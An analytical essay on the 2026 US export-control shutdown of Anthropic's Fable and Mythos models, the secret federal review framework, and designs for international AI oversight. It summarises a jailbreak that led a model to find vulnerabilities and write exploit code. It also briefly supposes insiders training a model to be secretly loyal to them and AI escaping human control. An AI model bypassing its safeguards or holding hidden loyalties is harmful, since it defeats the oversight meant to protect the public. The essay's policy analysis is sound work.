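No American law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, but in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models and got OpenAI to limit a launch. Officials acted without published criteria or a clear route of appeal, so the episode gives some idea of how central control works when nobody has designed it.

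### The order of June 2

In April, Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government early access to those models.

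The government's access would last up to 30 days, whereas an unsigned draft had asked for 90, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", whom the government would help choose. That can be well before the public gets the model, though some accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, describe the access as a review before public release.

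The order includes a disclaimer that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. The disclaimer covers only that section, and another clause expressly preserves any powers officials have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests.

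On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter using export-control powers to order the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier American use of export controls of this kind.

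The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. A senior official also blamed Anthropic's conduct, saying its "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's (2026) Fox Business report, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. If those requests came before the letter, his resistance helps explain the official's charge.

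Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed both the evidence and the procedure. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private groups had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, hardly any company could release a new one. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

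Anthropic's first account, on June 12, was somewhat milder than its second. It mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the code for exploiting one, which the company described on June 30 in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then it had tested other models, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same code. The administration gave no public technical explanation, so outsiders had only the company's description of the danger.

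### How access returned

The government dealt with OpenAI by making a request. On June 26 the company launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Also on June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).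 Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. It promised to give the government early access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also offered staff to work beside government testers, computing power for government research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbreak would score higher if it:

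- gave an attacker abilities that existing tools do not
- worked for many kinds of attack
- took little effort to turn into an attack
- was easy for other people to find

Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed standard for deciding when to act. By the company's own account, the Amazon technique would score low for the abilities it added, because much weaker models could do the same things.

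### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official said the voluntary framework was finished. The administration would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The next day, officials met representatives of more than ten AI companies to review it. They showed the details only to those companies and told them that models with openly available parameters were exempt for now, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business site Yicai. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so the framework may not have been finished.

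Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to the White House asking how it evaluated models and why it had imposed the controls on Anthropic. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the companies that had read the rules were large, and that officials had largely left out open-source developers. Large companies can build their next models with the rules in mind, which small companies can't do if they have never seen them.

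In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

### What the controls cost and whether they reduced risk

Three days after Fable's release, the public lost access to it for nearly three weeks. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The American organizations that regained Mythos had been without it for two weeks. They used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, which the June 2 order was meant to encourage. GPT-5.6 reached the general public at least 12 days later than OpenAI had planned. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

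The intervention also changed Fable. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The 99 percent figure does not show how much safer anyone became. A rough way to estimate the benefit is

benefit = *A* × 0.99 × *u* × *L*

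where *A* is the number of attackers who would try the technique, *u* is the share of them who could not get the same help elsewhere, and *L* is the average harm each would do. Suppose ten attackers a day try it among a million programming requests, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. That is about 5,000 frustrated programmers for ten blocked attackers, which may be well worth it if *u* is high. But Anthropic's tests suggest that *u* was close to zero for this technique. Opus 4.8, the model that answers blocked requests, was one of those that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same code.

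Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the danger. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, had examined the safeguards from before and after the change and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department sent its letter. Officials may, however, have had classified evidence of something worse. The commitments could also reduce risk later, since government testers now expect to see models and safeguards before release.

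The controls did nothing about the break-ins that had begun in January during Anthropic's own tests. Neither the company nor the government knew about them yet. Officials were concentrating on people who might misuse a model, but the break-ins involved no malicious user, and a ban on foreign users would not have stopped the tests.

### What the critics agree on

Ball, who doubts that compute thresholds work, had predicted in June that the voluntary programme would become compulsory licensing in practice. By June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he thought events had proved him right. He complained that nobody, not even the administration, knew what a developer had to do to be approved.

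The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval of AI models. Yet its analyst Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, prefers such approval to the 2026 controls. An agency like the FDA must give technical grounds for its decisions, follow procedures and answer to Congress. Under the 2026 controls, Anthropic had to negotiate privately, and the public learned about the alleged jailbreak from the press. Londoño wants Congress to create a regime with clear criteria, limited to significant risks.

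Adam Conner reached much the same diagnosis in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that another administration might have acted as this one did. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to override a restriction. To show how officials could abuse secret rules, he imagines them giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, though he offers no evidence that anyone has done this.

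Conner called the June 12 controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. They contradicted its spirit, but the disclaimer never covered export law. Heath (2026) had identified the broader problem in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* on June 8, four days before the letter. He argued that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. He could not have been reacting to the treatment of Anthropic, so his argument is better evidence than a complaint made afterwards.

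In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose its access to unreleased models, and Washington would be removing an independent check on American models while adding its own.

Other early responses to the order disagreed in more familiar ways. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* welcomed the rejection of licensing but was wary of officials identifying frontier models and choosing trusted partners. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* saw the government's test as a sound basis for mandatory review.

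People who want more regulation and people who want less object to the same features, chiefly secret criteria and the lack of an appeal. Their agreement is more persuasive than either side's objections would be alone, because the two sides would gain from opposite policies. But they agree only about procedure. If Congress wrote a law with public standards and court review, Conner and Anthropic would want it to include a power to block models, while Londoño would want that power to be very limited.

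The administration's best defence is that it had to act quickly. If the jailbreak had been universal, a public hearing would have shown attackers how to use it while the model was still online. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, and few people would want a month of consultation before a nuclear weapon was secured. But an emergency power can allow fast action and still require officials to tell the developer what is wrong. Anthropic was the only company that could fix Fable, and at first it had only a verbal description of the problem.

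### Judging the episode by the diagnostic questions

The historical schemes suggested questions to ask of any new one, and most of them have at least a partial answer here.

| Question | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Could the official measure improve while the danger grows? | Probably. The government's test covers cyber capabilities, and nobody outside can check even those results |
| How soon would a mistake show? | A needless ban shows at once. A missed danger can take months, as the January break-in did |
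| What happens to people who report bad news? | Officials acted quickly on Amazon's report. Anthropic's evidence that the danger was minor took over two weeks to get Fable back |
| Can those who bear the cost stop it? | Companies can negotiate and complain publicly. Users and small developers had no part in the talks |
| Do officials benefit even if the controls fail? | Yes. Companies have reason to please them whether or not anyone is safer |
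| Does anyone try another method? | State laws and the British institute continue, though the framework might restrict the institute's access |
| Is it hard to undo? | The shutdown was easy to reverse. The precedent may not be |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Fable would have stayed available with a narrow jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, added little |

Developers had the disadvantages of a central authority without knowing whom to persuade. Once the Commerce Department had acted, no other body could give Anthropic permission to serve foreign users. But authority within the government was scattered. The June order gave the NSA's director the job of designating models, but the Commerce Department restricted these two before the test for designation was due. In August, Yicai reported, the national cyber director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading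 the work together, with no one official in charge.

The courts offered little protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the department's export powers, exempts these decisions from most ordinary requirements for public rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that takes much longer than the few weeks when a new model is most valuable. Scott's fourth condition, a weak civil society, did not hold, because Congress, the press and rival think tanks all criticized the administration freely. But these critics could not get the administration to publish the framework.

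### Planning failure and arbitrary discretion

The episode lacks the confident scientific plan that defines high modernism. If Ball is right, American officials in June 2026 did not know what a safe model would look like. They had a worrying report and a legal power that happened to be available. The category of "foreign national" came from export law, and it fitted the problem so badly that Anthropic had to shut out Americans as well.

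The Diffusion Rule was much closer to a plan. The government published its chip quotas, so Nvidia and foreign governments could show what was wrong with them. Nobody could do the same with the criteria for releasing Fable, because they weren't public.

Statistics offers a way to describe the difference. Suppose every model has a right level of strictness, and each decision misses it by some amount. The average squared error is

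error = bias² + variance

A planner who applies the same bad rule to every model has a large bias and almost no variance. If the rule is always 3 points too strict, its squared error is 9. An official who decides each case on instinct may be right on average but typically miss by 3 points in either direction, which also gives an average squared error of 9. Averaging three independent officials' judgments would cut this second error to 3, but three officials who all applied the planner's rule would still have an error of 9.

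Detecting the two errors also takes different evidence. Anyone can compare a published rule with its results, as critics did with compute thresholds, but showing that decisions are arbitrary takes many similar cases and the reasons for each. The public knows of two cases from June, and the government gave detailed reasons for neither.

Unlimited discretion is therefore a different failure from high modernism, and in one respect a safer one, because an official with no plan is less likely to impose the same mistake on a whole industry for decades. But companies that don't know the rules will try to please whoever enforces them. Anthropic was already in dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that investors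 would worry that the government could switch off its products. No public evidence shows that the June 12 letter was retaliation, but nobody can rule it out while the reasons are secret, and other companies have to guess what those reasons were.

Howard's objection to concentrated power fits this case better than Scott's objection to planning. The remedies can also conflict, because criteria flexible enough to keep up with the technology give an arbitrary official more room for favouritism. A law can reduce this conflict by keeping the procedure fixed while letting officials revise the tests.

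The failures can also combine. If the government comes to rely on its classified test and uses export controls against any developer that fails it, the regime will have both a planner's fixed measure and an official's unlimited discretion, and outsiders will not be able to correct either.

### Whether the quick reversal was adaptation

The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, whereas the government took 15 years to drop its measure of supercomputers. Some of what happened while the Fable controls were in place looks like learning. Government and company experts examined the Amazon report together, Anthropic changed a safeguard, and access returned in stages, beginning with organizations that defend important systems.

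But an adaptive regime corrects its rules, and the government had stated no rule to correct. The new classifier may have justified lifting the controls if the danger was real. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the controls were a mistake from the start, though the government never said so. The timing is consistent with both explanations. Bove observes that the industry ended up roughly where it had been before the intervention, except that Anthropic would cooperate more closely with the White House. Because the reversal depended on a company's promises, it gives little idea of what would satisfy officials next time.

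The administration's later actions are mixed evidence. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. That description is odd, because the country had forced a model off the market three months earlier.

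The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on December 3. By December 31, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards and aims to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, agreed the dates with the companies.

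These commitments are public, so in February anyone can ask which companies kept them. That is an improvement on the secret framework. But the commitments are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline, and the companies will choose their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did. None of the commitments limits the Commerce Department's power to send another letter.

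## Designing an international body

When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, people in every other country lost access to Fable, and their governments had no say. An international body could give those governments a say in such decisions. It could also deal with a danger that no country can control alone, since a catastrophic model built in one country could harm people worldwide. But any mistake the body made would apply in every country at once.

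### Four jobs and what an error costs

An international body could study AI, monitor developers, grant permission to train or release models, or build the most advanced systems itself. Proposals often combine these jobs. Mistakes generally do more damage and become harder to correct as a body moves from studying AI to building it.

A body that studies AI publishes assessments, which governments can ignore. In 2007 the UN's climate panel wrongly reported that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. Other scientists objected, the panel admitted the error in January 2010, and most of the damage was to its reputation.

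A monitoring body can wrongly report that everyone is keeping an agreement. A country that holds back its own developers because of that report could fall behind one that is cheating. The body can also falsely accuse a country of cheating, which could lead to sanctions or even an attack. Governments can check some of what the body reports using their own intelligence services.

If a world licensing body refused a useful model, no country could try it and learn that it was safe. Peltzman could estimate the cost of America's 1962 drug law partly because Britain had looser rules. Under a single world regulator, he would have had no country with different rules to use as a comparison. If the body approved a dangerous model, a country that relied on the approval would have no review of its own.

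When a single body builds the most capable AI system, any mistake it makes becomes part of that system. No rival has the skill to find the mistake, and the people who would have to admit it are running the project. In 1946, the United States proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear technology, with an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to accept inspections while the United States still had nuclear bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, promotes nuclear power and monitors how countries use nuclear material, but it doesn't run their nuclear industries.

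### Whether to merge the AI projects

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their leading AI projects into a single project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The research organization Forethought examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

The first argument for merging Western AI companies into a single project is that it would end the race between them. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason to cut its safety tests short. Pooling everyone's chips might also increase the American lead over China, which would give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Thieves would also have fewer systems to attack, and the government could help guard the remaining one.

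Merging AI projects could also reduce the risk of an accident. If five projects each have an independent 2 percent chance of building something catastrophic, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent. Merging them into a single project with the same 2 percent chance would lower the risk to 2 percent. But if the danger comes from a flaw in a method that all five use, they will tend to fail together, and merging them would reduce the risk much less.

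Forethought doubts several of the other benefits. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American project's work, so the American lead might not grow. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the Americans down, though someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would count that as a benefit. Competition can also make companies safer, because they examine one another's products and want to look responsible. Anthropic, for example, searched its records in 2026 only after a rival had disclosed a break-in.

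The main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and it could keep its best models to itself without losing customers. It would probably work closely with the president. A small group inside it might train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and few outsiders would be able to detect this. The law could impose checks and balances, but Forethought points out that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a government could drop them more easily.

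Its best guess is that merging would be bad overall, though it calls the question very unclear and warns against confidence that a merger would be good. The guess depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many people in the field do. A reader who puts that risk at 50 percent could accept nearly all of the analysis and still favour a merger, provided the merger would reduce the risk.

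The guess also depends on the government being able to regulate several projects well. The secret criteria of 2026 are evidence against that, but they also give little reason to trust the same government to run a monopoly.

High training costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily the single merged project that some supporters say is coming anyway. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. There are also intermediate designs. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let many companies adapt and sell its models. Or several projects could continue, but need approval from a central body, which would build nothing itself, before training a significantly more capable system.

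Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project that several governments would run together. Shared control would make it harder for one president to seize the system. The partners would still have to decide who could hold copies of the model, and a government that left could take its scientists and much of their knowledge home.

### Lessons from other international regimes

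*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) is the most systematic comparison of one world body with many. It looks for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. Trade governance is highly centralized because the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of it, while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of agreements that together form a regime complex.

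Three considerations favour centralization:

- **Power.** A single strong body can influence governments even outside its own field. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules.
- **Efficiency.** Separate bodies duplicate one another's work, and in AI they would all compete for the same scarce experts.
- **Participation.** Poorer countries and civil society groups can't afford to send people to every meeting.

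The WTO example also shows a cost of power, since some of the measures that negotiators avoided might have been useful.

The slowness of international negotiations counts against centralization. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more countries, because the later talks also covered services and patents and created the WTO. Even so, a 91-month negotiation ending in December 2026 would have begun in May 2019, three months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could not reliably do arithmetic.

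A central body can also be brittle. Companies that want to capture it need to lobby only one institution, and old procedures can be hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found in the 1990s. If a prominent AI body failed publicly, governments might lose interest in better proposals. A system of separate bodies fails completely only if they all fail together. But it can still be captured, because only powerful countries and companies can send representatives to every forum.

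The remaining difficulty is a trade-off between how many countries join and how strict the rules are. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement kept its legal duties light so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States has since left it twice.

This trade-off may be milder for AI than for climate, because only a few countries can currently build frontier models. A strict agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the danger at first, but less as other countries caught up.

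Cihon and colleagues think forum shopping can help or hurt. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body eventually to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But changing forums also helped campaigners against landmines. When talks in a UN weapons forum stalled, sympathetic governments negotiated the 1997 Ottawa Treaty outside it. The treaty bans the mines completely, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

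Scattered bodies sometimes organize themselves. The post-war tariff agreement and many smaller trade deals eventually came together in the WTO, but this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues think that centralization doesn't in itself make a body brittle and that design matters far more. They suggest sunset clauses, regular renegotiation and a structure that lets members add new parts. They also warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". An ineffective body can block better efforts for years if it survives instead of collapsing and making room for another.

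Like Scott, they argue from selected examples, so they cannot say how often central bodies become brittle. They also admit that structure may be the wrong thing to fix, since the WTO had strong American support and might have achieved little without it. Two treaties with a single centre each, one on the ozone layer and one on nuclear weapons, allow a closer look at how much design contributes.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened its rules

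Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, developed countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, a cut too small to solve the problem.

The negotiators expected to learn more, so they wrote a procedure for revision into the treaty:

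1. Panels of experts report on the science, the environmental effects and the available technology.
2. The member countries reassess the controls at least every four years, using those reports.
3. They can tighten the limits on any chemical already on the treaty's list. If they cannot reach consensus, a large majority is enough.
4. The new limit binds every member after about six months, without a new treaty for each parliament to ratify.

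In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000. In 1992, after evidence of worse ozone depletion, they brought the deadline for developed countries forward to 1996.

Adding a new chemical to the list was harder because it required an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members could therefore correct a limit quickly but were slow to respond to dangers from unlisted chemicals.

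The treaty's success created such a danger. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of the most common HFC warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The treaty encouraged this substitution while other negotiators were trying to limit warming. Cihon and colleagues blame the lack of a central authority that could settle conflicts between environmental agreements.

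The controls also ranked chemicals only by their effect on ozone, so HFCs looked perfect even though they warm the climate. Members did not agree to cut HFCs until 2016, in the Kigali Amendment, 29 years after the original treaty. The mistake was less serious than it sounds, because the CFC that had been standard in refrigerators was several times worse for the climate than the HFC that replaced it. But HFC use was growing fast, and an expert panel with a wider remit could have pressed for limits earlier.

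The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement might lack. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could earn money from the substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer members to comply.

Scientists could also check compliance with the CFC ban by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. This method did not rely on governments' figures, but it would not work for AI because a secret training run leaves no such trace in the air.

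### What the nuclear agency missed in Iraq

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. Iraq was a member. Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked that the nuclear material a country had declared was still where the country said it was. At Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, they regularly verified reactor fuel in some buildings while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in others.

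Inspectors could report accurately on the declared nuclear fuel and still give a false picture of the country. Any regime that inspects only what developers choose to register has the same weakness.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider access to the country. They found a large programme to enrich uranium, partly with an electromagnetic method that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Outsiders had been watching for newer techniques. An AI inspector who looks only for huge training runs could similarly miss a model that gained its abilities by distillation.

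The agency then changed its methods. It began taking samples that can reveal traces of undeclared work, and in 1992 these suggested that North Korea had understated how much plutonium it had produced. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear activity and let inspectors visit more locations, often with only 24 hours' notice.

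Wider access gave better results in Iraq itself. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own searches later confirmed that the agency was right. Accurate findings do not by themselves give a monitor power over what governments do with them.

About 140 countries have brought the Additional Protocol into force, but each had to agree separately. Iran stopped applying it in 2021. North Korea never accepted it, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

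The ozone and nuclear regimes both learned from their mistakes, which supports the claim that a central body need not be brittle. The Montreal Protocol had a schedule for reviewing new evidence, whereas a war exposed the IAEA's failure in Iraq, and the agency then took six years to agree on a general remedy. Better design could have shortened those six years, but it probably could not have got inspectors into Iraq's secret buildings before the war, because the Iraqi government would have had to agree.

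### Current proposals

By December 2026 the main proposals ranged from a treaty that could stop AI training around the world to principles that governments would adopt voluntarily.

| Proposal | What it would centralize | How members could change it | How a country could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to halt superintelligence | Limits on training, chips and research | A small council, at first the United States and China, could move the thresholds | It would face export controls, sanctions and possibly forcible disruption of its AI work |
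| UN panel and dialogue on AI | Scientific assessment and discussion, excluding military AI | The General Assembly can revise the terms, with a review due in September 2027 | It has no duties to escape and can ignore the reports |
| Manchester Compact | Shared principles, perhaps with common testing standards | Governments have not agreed a procedure | As a political commitment, it would let a country simply stop complying |

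### An agreement to halt superintelligence

Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A more recent plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want a coalition led by the United States and China to do four things:

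1. Ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
2. Require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.
3. Move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
4. Restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The coalition would therefore monitor and grant permission. It would build nothing at first, though the halt might end with a development project under worldwide monitoring.

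The plan takes account of what went wrong in Iraq. It does not rely on countries to declare their chips, and would use intelligence agencies, electricity records, whistleblowers and inspections on demand to find hidden ones. A rough calculation shows how thorough the search would have to be. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so *n* of them reach the banned level after

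10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × *n*) seconds

A computation that would take 16 chips about five years would take 18 days at a secret site with 1,600 chips. That many chips is around 1 percent of the 140,000 that smugglers may have taken into China in 2024. Inspectors could not count on finding such a site before it finished the computation, so they would have to account for nearly every chip beforehand.

The same number also matters for the right to leave. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw with three months' notice, and a member of the Montreal Protocol with a year's. A country could give notice that it was leaving an AI treaty and finish a forbidden training run long before its withdrawal took effect, unless inspectors kept control of its chips during the notice period.

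Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think this plan would fail without such restrictions. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed limit. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, developers could legally train an equally capable model after about 15 months. A single invention can also arrive with little warning and save as much compute as two years of ordinary progress.

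This is the part of the plan most exposed to Scott's criticism. Officials would have to decide which ideas lead towards superintelligence before anyone had tried them. They would also question and monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills, who are the most likely to notice that a rule was wrong. The plan makes exceptions for specialized AI, such as self-driving cars, but researchers working on general methods for making AI safer might often be unsure whether the exceptions covered their work.

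A two-member council could change a threshold much faster than 125 trade negotiators could reach an agreement. Other countries would have to accept what the United States and China decided, at least until the two admitted other members. If the two governments quarrelled, the council would be unable to make decisions.

The conditions for ending the halt are also vague. They might include several years of success in solving problems with making AI do what people intend, and wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. The officials responsible for deciding whether those conditions had been met might never say yes, because they would be blamed for any disaster that followed. A partial remedy could be modeled on the Montreal Protocol's assessments, which take place every four years. Outside experts would report on fixed dates, and the council would have to respond publicly.

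Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but think the present course carries more risk of tyranny because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. However, they also doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence in time, which weakens the comparison, since a small group ruling the world with it should then be one of the less likely outcomes. Extinction is their stronger reason for a halt, and anyone who shares their estimate of that risk could accept a good deal of surveillance to avoid it.

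They acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and suggested starting with transparency and building up in stages. Interest has grown since then. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence. World leaders raised the race to superintelligence at the UN that September. Responding for the campaign group Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency required practical solutions.

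The technology has also changed. The agreement is meant to stop training before AI can do much of the work of AI research. If a dangerous model already exists, Scher and colleagues say, governments must also control how people run it, which would take more invasive measures. A treaty that could adjust only its training limits would then have the same problem the ozone treaty had with HFCs. Its members could tighten those limits quickly, but the limits would not cover the growing danger from running existing models.

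### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN has chosen the least risky job for an international body, which is to study AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution from August, created a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members can share a nationality or employer. The panel publishes one main report a year, along with shorter briefs, and may not tell governments what to do. The resolution also created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasts up to two days.

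The panel released its preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel found that governments need scientific evidence, but clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. The panel has limited ability to solve this problem. It assesses existing research, so it depends on what companies and others choose to publish. An annual report is also slow for a field in which a model can be out of date within months, although the panel can update the General Assembly twice a year.

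The AI panel reports to the Dialogue, a forum that has very little power and can only discuss the panel's findings. The ozone panels, by contrast, reported to governments that could tighten a binding limit at their next meeting. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They had trouble agreeing. The European Union wanted AI governance based on human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to the same article, wider access to the technology is the subject most likely to produce commitments.

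The UN panel has breadth without depth, and the United States objected even to this weak body. The Inquirer reported that an American representative criticized the way the UN had chosen the panel and said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, but the objection suggests that Washington would also oppose an inspectorate.

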